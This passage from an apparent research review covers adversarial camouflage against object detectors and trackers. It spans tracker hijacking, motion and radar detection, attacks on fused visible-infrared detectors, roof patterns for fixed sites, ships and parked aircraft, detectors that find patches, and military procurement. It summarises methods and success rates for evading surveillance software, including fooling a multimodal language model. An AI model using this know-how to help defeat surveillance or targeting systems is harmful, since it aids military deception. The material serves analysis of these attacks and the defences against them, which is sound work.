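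The case suggests that a pattern could also disrupt a tracker by changing the label a detector gives an object. Detectors sometimes labelled the wrapped Peugeot a vase or a suitcase. A tracker like Uber's might have restarted its history of the car at each new label, even though the detector had found something every time. RAND's researchers recommend matching new detections to known objects regardless of their labels, which would remove this weakness.

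### When movement helps the attacker

A changing view normally makes an attacker's task harder, but several teams have tried to exploit it. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* describes an attack on YOLOv2 that used screens attached to a parked car to switch patterns as the view changed. The researchers tested it in an underground car park by walking around the car with a camera, 4 m away.

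From behind the car, a single fixed pattern on each of two screens fooled the detector in 74% of frames, and switching between two patterns raised this to 81%. Using three or four patterns made the results worse. From the side, one fixed pattern did best, at 90%, while switching between two reduced the rate to 12%. The best combination for a 90-degree arc from the back to the side reached 80%.

Most of the success therefore came from having a screen in view, and changing the pattern added little. A frame also counted as a success if the detector called the car a bus or a truck. When the team designed patterns to prevent all three labels, the best success rate over the same arc was 72%. Even if the attack succeeded in 80% of frames, a tracker that needs three detections in five frames would confirm the car in about 1.5 seconds, assuming independent errors and video at 30 frames a second.

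Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023), in *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk than Static Attacks?*, studied patterns designed to make a classifier give a chosen wrong label by adapting to an observer's position during an approach. Adapting the pattern raised success by more than 10% overall compared with a fixed pattern, and by up to 15% for some object classes. The advantage was less clear once the team allowed for the chance that the defender would notice the attack. A vehicle whose sides keep changing colour could easily attract attention from people and from software that looks for changes between frames.

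Attackers can also mislead the tracker about where an object is going. Jia and colleagues did this digitally in 20 driving videos, using perturbations that made the detector report a car slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker treated the shift as movement and adjusted its estimate of the car's speed. When the detector reported the true position again, the predicted position was too far away for the tracker to match the two.

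The attack took only two or three frames on average and succeeded nearly every time when it lasted three. Hiding the car for the same three frames worked in at most 25% of cases. The difference arises because a tracker can keep following a car through a short gap in detections, but normally accepts a box that appears close to the predicted position. Altering a single frame succeeded in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections.

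The attack could have serious consequences for a car following behind, but it is a poor way to hide. With the recommended settings, a false track may continue for up to 2 seconds, while the tracker needs only 0.2 seconds to confirm the real car again. The researchers chose the 20 videos by hand from a random sample of 100, and they didn't test a printed pattern.

Later research moved such attacks from video files into physical scenes. According to *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AttrackZone (2022) hijacked trackers by projecting patterns onto real scenes, and ControlLoc (2025) used physical attacks to change a detected object's apparent position and shape. The paper describes both as relying on patterns that change during the attack.

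One method uses fixed camouflage on a car. As another vehicle passes, its camera records the car from a changing angle, and the camouflage is designed to shift the car's detected position a little further in each frame. The passing vehicle's software then predicts that the camouflaged car is about to cut in, even though that car may be parked.

The team tested the idea by adding the camouflage to recorded driving scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset. For the two most common situations, they computed each pattern on four-fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest. By the third frame, the car's apparent position had moved 0.52 m on average. The simulated vehicle braked hard, at 3 m/s² or more, in 55% of cases with one set of prediction and planning software and 62% with another.

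The highest success rate, 87.5% (seven of eight scenes), is weaker evidence because the team tested that pattern on the same scenes used to compute it. In a separate comparison, when the team left out the step that selected scenes with a large change of angle, the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 35% with one set of software and from 65% to 52% with the other. The method worked better when the angle changed a lot but the relative speed was low, so its success depended more on the changing view than on fast movement.

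The attack still needs detailed knowledge of the other side's detector. When the team tried patterns on detectors they weren't made for, the apparent shift was never more than 0.13 m by the third frame, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 m on the intended ones. Ju and colleagues have not tested the camouflage on a real car. They also designed it to keep the car detectable, because the false path depends on the tracker following the car. The camouflage could therefore make another vehicle brake, but it would not hide the car from an observer.

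## What gives a moving object away besides its appearance?

Movement changes the picture from one frame to the next and shifts the frequency of a radar echo. Software can detect both effects without recognising the object, so a pattern that hides a truck from an object detector may do nothing to hide its movement. A bold pattern can make the movement easier to detect in video. However, motion detection loses targets that stop or move slowly, and it can't easily pick out one truck in traffic.

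### Differences between frames

The simplest method subtracts one frame from the next. Anything that stayed still cancels out, and anything that moved leaves a trace. If the camera is moving too, the software first has to align the frames. Lamdouar, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Betrayed by Motion*, built a system of this kind to find camouflaged animals in video. It calculates the difference image

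*R* = |*T*(*I*_{*t*+1}) − *I_t*|

where *I_t* is the frame at time *t* and *T* shifts, turns and stretches the next frame until its background lines up.

Suppose a road has a brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a plain car 8 pixels long has a brightness of 0.3. When the car moves forward 2 pixels, it covers two pixels of road and uncovers two others. These four pixels each change by 0.2, for a total of 0.8, and the six in between stay the same. If the car instead has black and white stripes 2 pixels wide, the six middle pixels flip between black and white and the four at the ends each change by 0.5, for a total of 8, ten times as much.

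Paint weakens the signal only if it matches the background. A car with a brightness of exactly 0.5 would produce no signal in this example, though on a real road its shadow would still move. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for Background Subtraction* (2017) lists camouflage among the difficulties for motion detection, because most methods compare pixel brightness or colour. Ordinary camouflage therefore helps somewhat to hide a moving object, while a high-contrast adversarial print would probably make it easier to detect.

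Motion is most useful when the target is too small to recognise. Some aircraft carry cameras that film a whole district at once, so each vehicle covers only a few pixels. According to *ClusterNet* (2017), detectors that relied on appearance failed on such footage, and all the leading methods at the time used motion. In *On Learning Vehicle Detection in Satellite Video* (2020), Pflugfelder, Weissenfeld and Wagner report F₁ scores of 0.26 to 0.82 for earlier methods such as background subtraction and frame differencing. The F₁ score is 1 if the software finds every vehicle and raises no false alarms. Their own neural network scored 0.84 on a video of Las Vegas. At these scales, a pattern on a vehicle would be too small for the camera to record, but the vehicle's movement would still show.

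### When motion detection fails

A review of surveillance methods, *Decomposition into Low-rank plus Additive Matrices for Background/Foreground Separation* (2015), lists three conditions for reliable results: a fixed camera, constant light and a static background. Outdoor footage often meets none of these conditions.

Motion-based methods fail most obviously when a target stops. *ClusterNet* calls the inability to detect stopped vehicles their biggest drawback. Software that compares each frame with a stored background may also eventually treat a parked vehicle as part of that background.

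Slow targets are hard to detect by their motion too. At 0.3 m per pixel and 30 frames a second, a person walking at 1.5 m/s moves only a sixth of a pixel between frames. Comparing frames a second apart increases the shift to 5 pixels, but it also gives the light and the camera's position more time to change.

Camera shake can make the whole scene appear to move. Rotating the example camera used earlier by only 0.035 degrees shifts the picture by one pixel, which leaves a trace at every sharp edge. *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera* (2020), another review, finds that methods designed for fixed cameras can handle only small camera movements. Moving leaves and branches cause similar false alarms, although the review cites a 2015 assessment that moving backgrounds and camera shake were within reach of the best methods.

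In aerial video, tall buildings can seem to move. Software usually aligns the frames as if the ground were flat, so rooftops appear to slide across it as the aircraft passes. The motion detector in *Multi-Cue Vehicle Detection for Semantic Video Compression In Georegistered Aerial Videos* (2019) detected this false motion as well as real vehicles. The system therefore also runs a detector that recognises vehicles by appearance, and it reports a moving vehicle when both detect one.

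*Detecting and Tracking Small Moving Objects in Wide Area Motion Imagery (WAMI)* (2019) describes a system that marks even very slight differences between frames, then uses a neural network to reject false alarms. An adversarial pattern that fooled this network could still make it reject a real truck. But the camera would have to record the pattern clearly enough, and the network also uses changes in the scene over time.

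In traffic, a difference image marks every moving vehicle, so it doesn't show which one is the target. Low frame rates also make it harder to follow one vehicle between frames. *ClusterNet* describes footage of about 1.25 frames a second, in which a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s moves 12 m between frames. A tracker could easily confuse it with the car behind.

### Optical flow

Optical flow is an estimate of where each part of a picture moves in the next frame. Lamdouar and colleagues define it as the shift *F* that satisfies

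*I_t*(**x**) = *I*_{*t*+1}(**x** + *F*(**x**))

where **x** is a position in the picture. If a drone's movement shifts the ground 3 pixels to the left while a truck shifts 7 pixels to the right, the truck stands out as a patch with a different flow, whatever its colour.

The software needs visible detail to match between frames, so camouflage that blends into the background can mislead it. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Motion Handling for Video Camouflaged Object Detection*, report that errors in optical flow lowered accuracy on camouflaged objects by 10.79% compared with their own method, which doesn't calculate the flow explicitly. A distinctive adversarial print, by contrast, gives the software plenty of detail to match.

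Repeating patterns can partly hide motion. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels seem to stay still if the vehicle moves exactly 10 pixels between frames. The illusion depends on the speed and frame rate, and the vehicle's ends and shadow still move. Lamdouar and colleagues calculate flow with a neural network, so an attacker could also try to design a pattern that fools that network. Distance and viewing angle would cause the same problems for this pattern as for any other printed pattern.

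### Why results about people don't carry over directly

People are also good at spotting movement. In *Adaptive camouflage of moving targets*, Van der Burg, Hogervorst and Toet (2020) used recorded images to simulate soldiers standing, walking or running in places such as bushland and a town. Volunteers had to find the soldiers as quickly as possible. The soldiers wore a standard Dutch woodland uniform, a fixed pattern matched to the local background, or a pattern that adapted as they moved. Moving soldiers were generally easier to find than still ones, even with adaptive camouflage. The matched pattern still usually worked much better than the standard uniform.

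*Adaptive Camouflage for Moving Objects* (2021), a journal article on the research, adds that the start of a movement, rather than movement itself, attracted attention. It also says the adaptive design worked better than a suit displaying the exact background behind the soldier, because the design allowed for different viewing directions.

*Conspicuity of moving soldiers* (Beintema, Toet and de Vries, 2011) measured outdoors how far to one side of a soldier an observer could look and still notice him. According to the study's fitted curves, observers could notice a soldier in woodland uniform standing still in front of a forest when looking up to 4.5 m to one side. At 80 m from the observer, walking increased this to about 30 m. For a still soldier in a pale desert uniform, poorly matched to the forest, it was 35 m. Walking therefore cancelled most of the advantage of wearing the right uniform.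 The study used only two trained observers per trial, and they knew where the soldier was.

These results don't transfer directly to object detectors, because most of them process each frame separately and so don't respond to movement itself. Frame differencing does, but it marks a steady walker in every pair of frames and doesn't respond specially to the first step. People can also miss something because they are looking elsewhere, while software checks the whole picture. But people and motion detectors share at least one weakness, which is that they can lose a target when it stops moving. Beintema's observers complained that they lost the soldier as soon as he stopped.

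### Radar that picks out movement

Radar can detect movement in a single look, without comparing pictures. It sends out radio waves and records their echoes. An echo from an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency, and one from a receding object at a slightly lower frequency. This Doppler shift is

Δ*f* = 2*vf* / *c*

where *v* is the object's speed along the line of sight, *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* is the speed of light. At 10 GHz, a truck approaching at 15 m/s shifts its echo by 1,000 Hz. The radar can filter out echoes whose shift matches that of the ground and keep the rest.

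A surface pattern can't change the frequency shift, which depends on the truck's speed. Ordinary paint and printed film are much thinner than the radar's 3 cm wavelength, so most of the signal passes through them and reflects off the metal underneath. Radar-absorbing paint would weaken the echo without changing its frequency, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive to be likely on ground targets.

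A truck driving at right angles to the radar's line of sight produces almost no Doppler shift, however fast it goes. Slow targets are also hard to separate from the ground when the radar itself is moving. If an aircraft flies at 200 m/s with a radar beam 1 degree wide pointing sideways, the ground at the edges of the beam approaches or recedes at up to 1.7 m/s, so its echoes can mask a person walking at 1.5 m/s. A truck approaching at 15 m/s is well outside that range. Radars with several receiving antennas can cancel much of the ground's echo, but branches swaying in the wind may still resemble a slow target. Traffic is also a problem because ordinary cars produce the same shifts as a military truck.

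Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a picture from echoes collected along the sensor's path, works best on stationary objects. If a truck 20 km from an aircraft approaches it at 5 m/s, the aircraft's SAR picture shows the truck about 500 m from its true position, often smeared. A truck that stops to avoid Doppler detection therefore becomes easier to recognise in a SAR picture.

### Reflectors against SAR

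Paint has little effect on SAR images, but metal reflectors can change them. Zhang and colleagues simulated corner reflectors, made of three metal plates at right angles that send radar pulses back towards the sensor. They trained a detector on SAR images of ten types of military vehicle pasted into larger scenes, then added the calculated echo of a reflector 1 foot (30 cm) wide.

| Test pictures | Mean average precision |
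|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining the detector | 56% |

The detector had to classify each vehicle as well as locate it, so some of the drop to 32% may come from vehicles it found but misclassified. The recovery to 56% shows that a detector can learn to recognise vehicles despite a small reflector, at least when it trains on reflectors in the same position. Zhang and colleagues add that reflectors draw attention to the area, and that the other side might send a camera for a closer look.

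They expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide everything nearby, though they didn't test this. The echo's strength rises with the fourth power of the reflector's size, so doubling its width makes the echo 16 times as strong. A fixed site has room for plates several metres across and foundations to hold them steady. A vehicle would have to carry their weight, fit on the road and keep the plates at precise angles despite wind and vibration. Each reflector also works only over a limited range of directions. Operators can install several at a fixed site, facing different ways, but those on a vehicle turn with it.

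A reflector would also be counterproductive on a moving vehicle if the other side used Doppler radar. The stronger echo would carry the vehicle's Doppler shift and make the vehicle easier to detect.

### Combining sensors

A visible-light camera mostly records reflected light, a thermal camera records heat and a radar records echoes. Sensor fusion combines these sensors, either by comparing their separate detections or by feeding their data into one model. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes adversarial patterns less useful, because a printed patch that fools a camera would not fool a synthetic aperture radar.

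Suppose each of three sensors detects a truck 90% of the time and their errors are independent. If the system reports a truck when at least two sensors detect it, it succeeds 97% of the time. A pattern that cuts the camera's detection rate to 10% reduces the combined rate only to 83%. If one detection is enough, the combined rate is still 99% with the pattern, but the system also passes on every sensor's false alarms.

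Real sensor errors are often not independent. In the Uber crash described earlier, the car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to Zhang and colleagues, two of the three failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed even without an attacker. They also say the car's software appears to have relied on individual sensors as detections came in, instead of combining them.

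Sensor fusion puts a moving vehicle at a particular disadvantage because frame differencing and Doppler radar can add evidence of its motion. A parked vehicle provides no such evidence, but SAR and thermal cameras can still detect it.

### Attacks on fusion

Research since RAND's report shows that an attack can target more than one sensor. Dark surfaces absorb more sunlight and become warmer, so a printed pattern can affect a thermal picture as well as a visible one. *CDUPatch*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, uses this link between colour and heat. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes CamoShift, an attack that adds a patch resembling rust, dried mud or another natural texture, then shifts the object's position slightly in the infrared picture only. The detector receives conflicting evidence about where the object is and often reports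 nothing.

The attack was tested on four public datasets of paired visible and infrared images. The table gives results for COMO, a detector designed to combine both types of image.

| Picture set | Precision without an attack | Objects hidden by *CDUPatch* | Objects hidden by CamoShift | Precision under CamoShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroneVehicle | 0.88 | 55% | 64% | 0.22 |
| M3FD | 0.86 | 44% | 66% | 0.29 |
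| LLVIP | 0.93 | 24% | 57% | 0.26 |
| VEDAI | 0.86 | 50% | 63% | 0.33 |

A random patch hid only 3% to 9% of objects, so simply covering part of the object doesn't explain these results. Patches computed against COMO also worked on other detectors, hiding 78% of objects in DroneVehicle from YOLOv8 and 87% from C2Former, a fusion detector like COMO. Training YOLOv8 to resist attacks reduced CamoShift's success rate from 78% to 52%.

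However, Zhu and colleagues produced the infrared shift by editing the pictures. Their software erased the object, filled in the background and pasted the object back a short distance away, which someone painting a truck can't do. Without the shift, the camouflaged patch hid 44% of objects from COMO on DroneVehicle, fewer than *CDUPatch* did. The team also estimated the patch's infrared appearance from paired pictures instead of measuring a real patch, so the tests don't show how it would look at night or over a hot engine.

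The reason given for the shift is that visible and infrared cameras may record moving scenes at slightly different times. If the two cameras record 20 ms apart, a vehicle travelling at 15 m/s moves 30 cm between the images, or 6 pixels at 5 cm per pixel. A parked vehicle filmed by steady cameras would show no such mismatch. Movement might therefore help to hide a vehicle from a detector that uses both cameras, but the attacker can't control their timing.

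The visible and infrared clothing described earlier provides some physical evidence that attacks on combined cameras can work. Both the clothing and CamoShift were designed to fool cameras, and neither would remove the Doppler shift from a moving target's radar echo.

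## Why are large fixed targets more practical to disguise, and what limits them too?

A building has room for a pattern that would never fit on a truck. Its owner can compute the pattern for one background and a fairly narrow range of views, then test it and repair it. But the other side can photograph the site for years, needs to recognise it only once, and can train software to look for the pattern itself. The outdoor trials described earlier all used vehicles, so only reasoning and tests with edited pictures support the claim that fixed targets are more practical to disguise.

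### What a fixed site offers

RAND's researchers emphasize that a large fixed target has room for a large pattern. A 60 by 40 m hangar roof covers 2,400 square metres, slightly more than RAND's 160-pixel patch would cover at the scale of its satellite pictures. At 0.3 m per pixel, the roof is 200 pixels long and 133 wide, while a truck is only 15 or 20 pixels long. The owner could paint the roof in blocks a metre across, which the camera would record clearly because each would be more than three pixels wide.

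However, a larger object gives the detector more to recognise. A hangar 200 pixels long shows its ridge, its doors and the shape of its shadow. Size makes a disguise pattern easier to resolve in the image, but it doesn't make a building easier to hide than a car that fills the same number of pixels.

Buildings are seen from a narrower range of angles than cars. Satellites record mainly roofs, and suppliers usually deliver the pictures with north at the top, so a building's owner can compute the pattern for one rotation, whereas a pattern on a car has to work whichever way the car points. The other side can, however, rotate the pictures before running the detector, much as it can resize them. A roof pattern also needs some tolerance of changes in shape, because the satellite's viewing angle varies. A flat roof seen from 30 degrees off vertical shrinks to 87% of its width in one direction,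 and from 45 degrees to 71%. Drones can photograph a building from many more angles, so a site within their reach loses much of its advantage.

The owner of a building can calculate the light for every satellite pass, but that light changes with the seasons. Many imaging satellites pass over a place at about the same time of day. At 50 degrees north, the sun at 10:30 (solar time) is about 58 degrees above the horizon in late June and 14 degrees in late December. A building 10 m high therefore casts a shadow 6 m long in June and 40 m long in December, so a pattern painted for summer light may not work in winter.

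A fixed site's background also stays the same, apart from seasonal changes, but it isn't clear how much this helps to disguise it. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used an image-generating model to repaint vehicles in photographs. Some were aerial photographs of New Zealand at 12.5 cm per pixel, and others were ordinary ones, mostly of everyday scenes. One version of the method matched each vehicle to its immediate surroundings. The team notes that a moving vehicle would need constant repainting to keep matching, so a second version based the vehicle's appearance on something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car park or grass for a motorway. The table gives the detectors' average precision, so a lower score again means a better disguise.

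| Pictures and detector | No camouflage | Matched to immediate surroundings | Matched to type of scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial, Faster R-CNN | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Aerial, ViTDet | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Ordinary, Faster R-CNN | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary, ViTDet | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Both versions average 0.17 over the four tests. Knowing the exact background gave no consistent advantage against software, which weakens a common argument for fixed targets. But in both versions the model produced a new image for every vehicle, so the test doesn't show how well one paint pattern would disguise a truck as it drove from place to place.

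Having time to test the pattern may matter more. Du and colleagues computed their roof patches from photographs of the trial sites. The owner of a depot could do the same with a drone and commercial satellite pictures, then repaint whatever fails and touch up the colours as they fade. A truck crew can't test its pattern on every road. But the depot's owner can test only against the detectors it has, and if the other side installs a new model that defeats the disguise, nothing at the site will show it.

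### Ships are large and still move

A frigate might be 130 m long and 16 m wide, or roughly 430 by 50 pixels at 0.3 m per pixel. At sea, it is nearly always surrounded by water, so even though it moves, it shares two of a building's advantages: room for a pattern and a steady background. Unlike a building, however, it can point in any direction and leaves a wake.

In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, a 2020 study from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues tested patterns for frigates against classifiers that label ships as military or civilian. A successful pattern made a warship pass for a civilian vessel but did not hide it. They compare this to the dazzle paint of the world wars, which made a ship's speed and heading hard to judge without necessarily hiding the ship.

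The team marked an area on each of 500 photographs of frigates and trained a neural network to fill it with a pattern that fooled a classifier. In tests on six photographs, one pattern fooled its intended classifier on five, but fooled a deeper classifier, trained on the same pictures of frigates and cruise ships, on only one. Three classifiers trained on a much wider range of ships recognised all six frigates as military.

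To get a more general pattern, the researchers trained another one against four classifiers together. It partly succeeded, with each classifier labelling at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. However, these were the same classifiers the researchers had used to train the pattern.

The study included a control that the outdoor car trials lacked. When the team filled the marked area with a checkerboard or part of a cruise ship, every classifier still confidently labelled the frigates as military. Covering part of the hull was not enough to fool the classifiers, so the calculated pattern mattered.

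All the tests were digital. The software laid each pattern flat over the marked area in greyscale, without fitting it to a real hull or accounting for spray and rust. The photographs came from a website for ship enthusiasts, so they don't show how the patterns would look from a satellite. Earlier work by the same group found that its patches withstood added noise better than a loss of contrast or resolution, which is broadly consistent with the toy detector described earlier.

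The Norwegian study did not measure the effect of a ship's movement. Its results suggest that transfer remains a problem even with a large surface, since the patterns did poorly on classifiers they were not trained to fool.

### Aircraft on the ground

A parked bomber temporarily has most of the advantages of a fixed target. It sits on a known stretch of concrete, and overhead cameras see mainly its wings and body. Its crew can lay a sheet on or beside it and remove the sheet before take-off, so the disguise doesn't have to survive flight.

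Digital Trends reported on the best-known study of this case, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), by Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues. The researchers concluded that patches could be an alternative to traditional camouflage when a deep-learning model analyses the pictures, but that the idea still needed testing on other detectors and in the field, with printed patches on real objects.

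*The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) points out that the aircraft patches existed only in simulation and were not even projected realistically onto the aircraft. The detector looked for a single class of object, in pictures with little variety of size or viewpoint. Such uniform pictures would make the test too easy for a truck. They are more realistic for an aircraft parked under a satellite, though they still leave out the effects of ink, sunlight and the curve of the fuselage.

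Parked aircraft also suit a disguise because an observer who knows the airfield doesn't know what is on it today. The runways appear in years of old pictures, so paint can't conceal where they are. But the number and type of aircraft change from day to day, and a patch that hides one or two of them could still mislead.

### The other side needs only one good picture

Suppose a satellite photographs a site once a day and a pattern hides the site from recognition software in 99% of the pictures. If the errors are independent, the software will find the site after 100 days on average, compared with 3.3 seconds in RAND's estimate for video. But the chance of staying hidden for a whole year is only about 3%, rising to 69% if the pattern works in 99.9% of the pictures.

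A detection also stays useful for longer when the target is fixed. A truck travelling at 15 m/s can be 54 km away an hour later, so a single detection is soon out of date unless a tracker can follow it. A building will still be there the next month, so one detection is enough to put it on a list of targets, and the owner can't get it off the list by improving the paint.

Real errors would probably come in clusters, as they do in video. Pictures taken at the same time of day from similar angles have similar light, so a pattern might work all summer and then fail repeatedly in December, when shadows are long. It might also work for years if the satellite never takes the kind of picture that defeats it.

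Older pictures can also reveal a disguise. If the other side recorded a depot before its owner painted it, software can compare the new picture with the old one and detect the freshly painted roof. An owner could paint a new building as it goes up, but the construction work would be visible too. The disguise is therefore most useful for a site that nobody has identified yet, or for objects that come and go within a known one.

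People may also find a disguised site, though perhaps slowly. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues analyze, people review only what the software has detected, so a pattern that prevents detection also prevents review. Someone then has to find the site by chance, in a spot check or through a statistical alert, and the RAND team calls the time this takes highly variable. If analysts examined a random 1% of daily pictures, they would look at the site about three or four times a year.

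Once an analyst notices the pattern, the side using it quickly loses its advantage. Zhang and colleagues write that updating a model to resist one specific attack is often trivial. They estimate days to weeks to develop a response, hours to install new software, and weeks to train staff. They compare this to radio and radar in the Second World War, when the side that more quickly recognised and replaced a defeated device gained the advantage. A side that has to repaint 2,400 square metres of roof is at a disadvantage in such a contest, especially as it may not know that the other side has detected the first pattern.

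The defender could also replace the whole model. RAND's researchers tested a version of this on their small image classifier. The defender divides its training pictures among several models, uses one and keeps the others in reserve in case an enemy steals the one in use. A roof painted to fool the stolen model might not fool its replacement. But dividing the pictures weakened every model. Under an attack by someone with no inside knowledge, models trained on a third of the pictures were right only 10% to 12% of the time, compared with 18% for the model trained on all of them. The researchers advise keeping reserve models only when theft is very likely.

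### Software that looks for the pattern

A pattern can fool a truck detector and still be easy for another program to find. Van Etten tested this at the research arm of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. He pasted ten patches from earlier research, some designed to hide people and others aircraft, onto 1,667 satellite pictures. Each patch appeared at random sizes and positions, according to his shorter account, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. He used most of the pictures to train a program to detect the patches.

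The new detector had a nearly perfect F₁ score of 0.999 on 1,029 test pictures, but it had trained on the same ten patches, which were brightly coloured and freshly pasted. The result shows that a known pattern is easy to find, and a fixed site's pattern becomes known once an analyst has noticed it.

A harder test used drone photographs from many heights and angles. Van Etten made 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses, many of them partly transparent, hoping to make them less obvious. He trained a patch detector on ten of the patches and tested it on all 24. The table groups the F₁ scores by how much of the vehicle the patch covered, and leaves out two unusual patches.

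| Share of the vehicle covered | Number of patches | Score for finding vehicles | Score for finding the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | – | 0.55 | – |
| 12% | 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 16% | 4 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 25–30% | 9 | 0.30 | 0.84 |

Larger patches hid vehicles better but were also easier to detect, so having room for a large pattern is both an advantage and a drawback. The larger patches were usually more opaque as well, so size may not explain the whole trend. Van Etten's headline figure, that patches are 24% more detectable than the objects they hide, compares the average score for patches (0.68) with that for vehicles without them (0.55).

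The patch detector also worked on patches it had not trained on. It scored 0.73 on these, excluding two unusual ones, compared with 0.75 on its training set. But several of the new patches were close variants of the old ones, so this is weak evidence of how well the detector would work on a pattern from a different designer.

The two unusual patches were black and white. They reduced the vehicle detection score to 0.25 and 0.38, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten thinks it missed them because they looked so different from the coloured patches in its training set. That may not be the whole explanation, since two of the ten training patches have "gray" in their names. A detector trained on known patterns can still miss a new kind. Only two of the other 22 patches kept both scores below 0.55, and they barely affected vehicle detection.

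Finding a pattern also does not show what is under it. An owner with twenty roofs could paint all of them, and the other side would have to work out which one matters. But it would know where to look, and could send a drone or a radar aircraft, or have an analyst check older pictures.

### Patterns that blend in

Fang and colleagues partly address the problem of conspicuousness. Their method penalises colours and textures that differ from the surroundings, so that a repainted car in a field looks like part of the field. They asked people which of three methods best matched the chosen background. When the vehicle had to match its immediate surroundings, respondents chose theirs 53% of the time, against 37% for the better of the two rivals. Their method's share rose to 85% when the vehicle had to match a typical feature of the scene.

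That question measures how well the colours match, not whether a person would overlook the car. An analyst searching a picture for vehicles might still notice the car's shape or shadow. The method deliberately preserves light and shade on the car to keep its structure intact, which may help a person recognise it.

The blended patterns also fooled software they were not designed against. Patterns computed against Faster R-CNN lowered the average precision of another detector, YOLOv8, from 0.95 to 0.19 on the aerial pictures. A multimodal language model, which can answer questions about images, correctly detected whether a vehicle was present in 96% of the original pictures but only 11% of the altered ones. These results show that a disguise can fool different models without a bold print.

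The physical evidence is much more limited. Fang and colleagues 3D-printed small models, fixed them to a white board, projected the camouflage onto them and photographed them with a phone. The detector's confidence clearly fell, but a projector can change the pattern for every photograph, which paint can't do. They acknowledge that their method doesn't account for the vehicle's three-dimensional shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint.

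These limits are less serious for a flat roof under a satellite than for a car on a road, because the roof has little shape to model and the camera sees it from a modest range of angles. Someone would still need to test the method on buildings, at satellite resolution, and against software that compares old and new pictures. A pattern that resembles the surrounding field may escape a patch detector like Van Etten's, but comparison software may still detect that the roof used to be grey.

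### Nets, covers and decoys

A great advantage of an ordinary cover is that it doesn't depend on the other side's software. A closed shed hides a missile launcher from every detector and every analyst who looks at the picture. It works at any resolution, and a model update won't defeat it.

Zhang and colleagues' case for cheaper, non-adversarial methods is clearest for radar. Transmitters can put false information into a radar picture that misleads both people and software, so the RAND team sees no operational sense in a signal that fools only the software. By the same reasoning, a camouflage net is better than a printed adversarial pattern, unless the pattern is much cheaper or the net gets in the way.

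Besides the large corner reflectors described earlier, power lines can help hide a fixed site from radar by causing interference that obscures small objects from some angles. The RAND researchers find this somewhat plausible for stationary objects near suitable infrastructure. They reject hiding behind a hill or a larger structure because the radar may view the object from the other side.

Nets can also fail against hyperspectral imagers, which record many narrow bands of colour and so can separate green cloth from green leaves that look alike to an ordinary camera. MIT Technology Review describes one that the US Air Force used in Afghanistan and that could spot tanks under camouflage. Adversarial paint would probably do no better, since its designers compute the pattern for ordinary red, green and blue images.

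Some places are also hard to cover with nets. A net over a runway would stop aircraft from using it, and one over a busy loading yard would need tall supports. A painted pattern leaves the surface usable. If the site needs a cover anyway, the owner could print a pattern on it, and the extra cost would be mostly design and ink.

Computed patterns may work better as decoys than as a way to hide things. Van Etten suggests, as future work, testing whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make software report a full car park. Such a decoy needs plenty of ground that its owner controls, which a fixed site often has. A conspicuous pattern is also less of a problem, because a decoy is meant to be detected. A person who checked the picture would see only a painted field, but the check would still take time.

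### What armed forces have asked for, and what they have done

The US Navy has asked for camouflage that goes far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The National Interest's *How China or Russia Could Trick a U.S. Spy Satellite* quotes a Navy request for camouflage that makes software misclassify objects seen from directly overhead to 45 degrees off vertical, at heights from 300 feet (91 m) to outer space. The Navy also wanted each pattern tested against several classifiers to find out whether it worked generally or only on one of them. The Navy's example was a Honda Civic that software classifies as a tank, or a tank that it classifies as a Civic.

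A satellite 500 km up is about 5,500 times as far from the ground as a drone at 300 feet, and none of the trials described earlier tested a distance close to that.

According to the article, the Navy's stated purpose was defensive, to learn how an enemy might deceive American software and then correct the weakness. Digital Trends, citing New Scientist, reports that three companies won contracts and that the second stage would produce "foolkits" of stickers or paint templates for aircraft and vehicles. *DECISIVE ANALYTICS Corporation Wins Navy SBIR PHI Computer Learning Obfuscating Adversarial Kit*, a company announcement in Defense Daily, describes a Navy contract for a portable camouflage kit, beginning with two classifiers trained on military and commercial vehicles. The close similarity suggests that this was one of the three contracts, but the announcement doesn't confirm it.

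These projects focused on mobile equipment, the kind of target for which RAND later judged large patterns impractical. The Pentagon's research agency also wanted ways to disrupt neural-network vision without knowing how its developers had built or trained it, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Tech That Can Trick Computer Vision* (2020). These accounts are evidence of demand, but none reports a pattern in service.

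*The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, examines threats to the software that analyses satellite pictures. Its references include the parked-aircraft study and the Australian car trial, but also research on stealing models and on planting hidden weaknesses in them during training, and reports from 2023 of electromagnetic interference over Crimea. A building's owner who could tamper with the other side's model or jam its radar would have less need to paint the roof.

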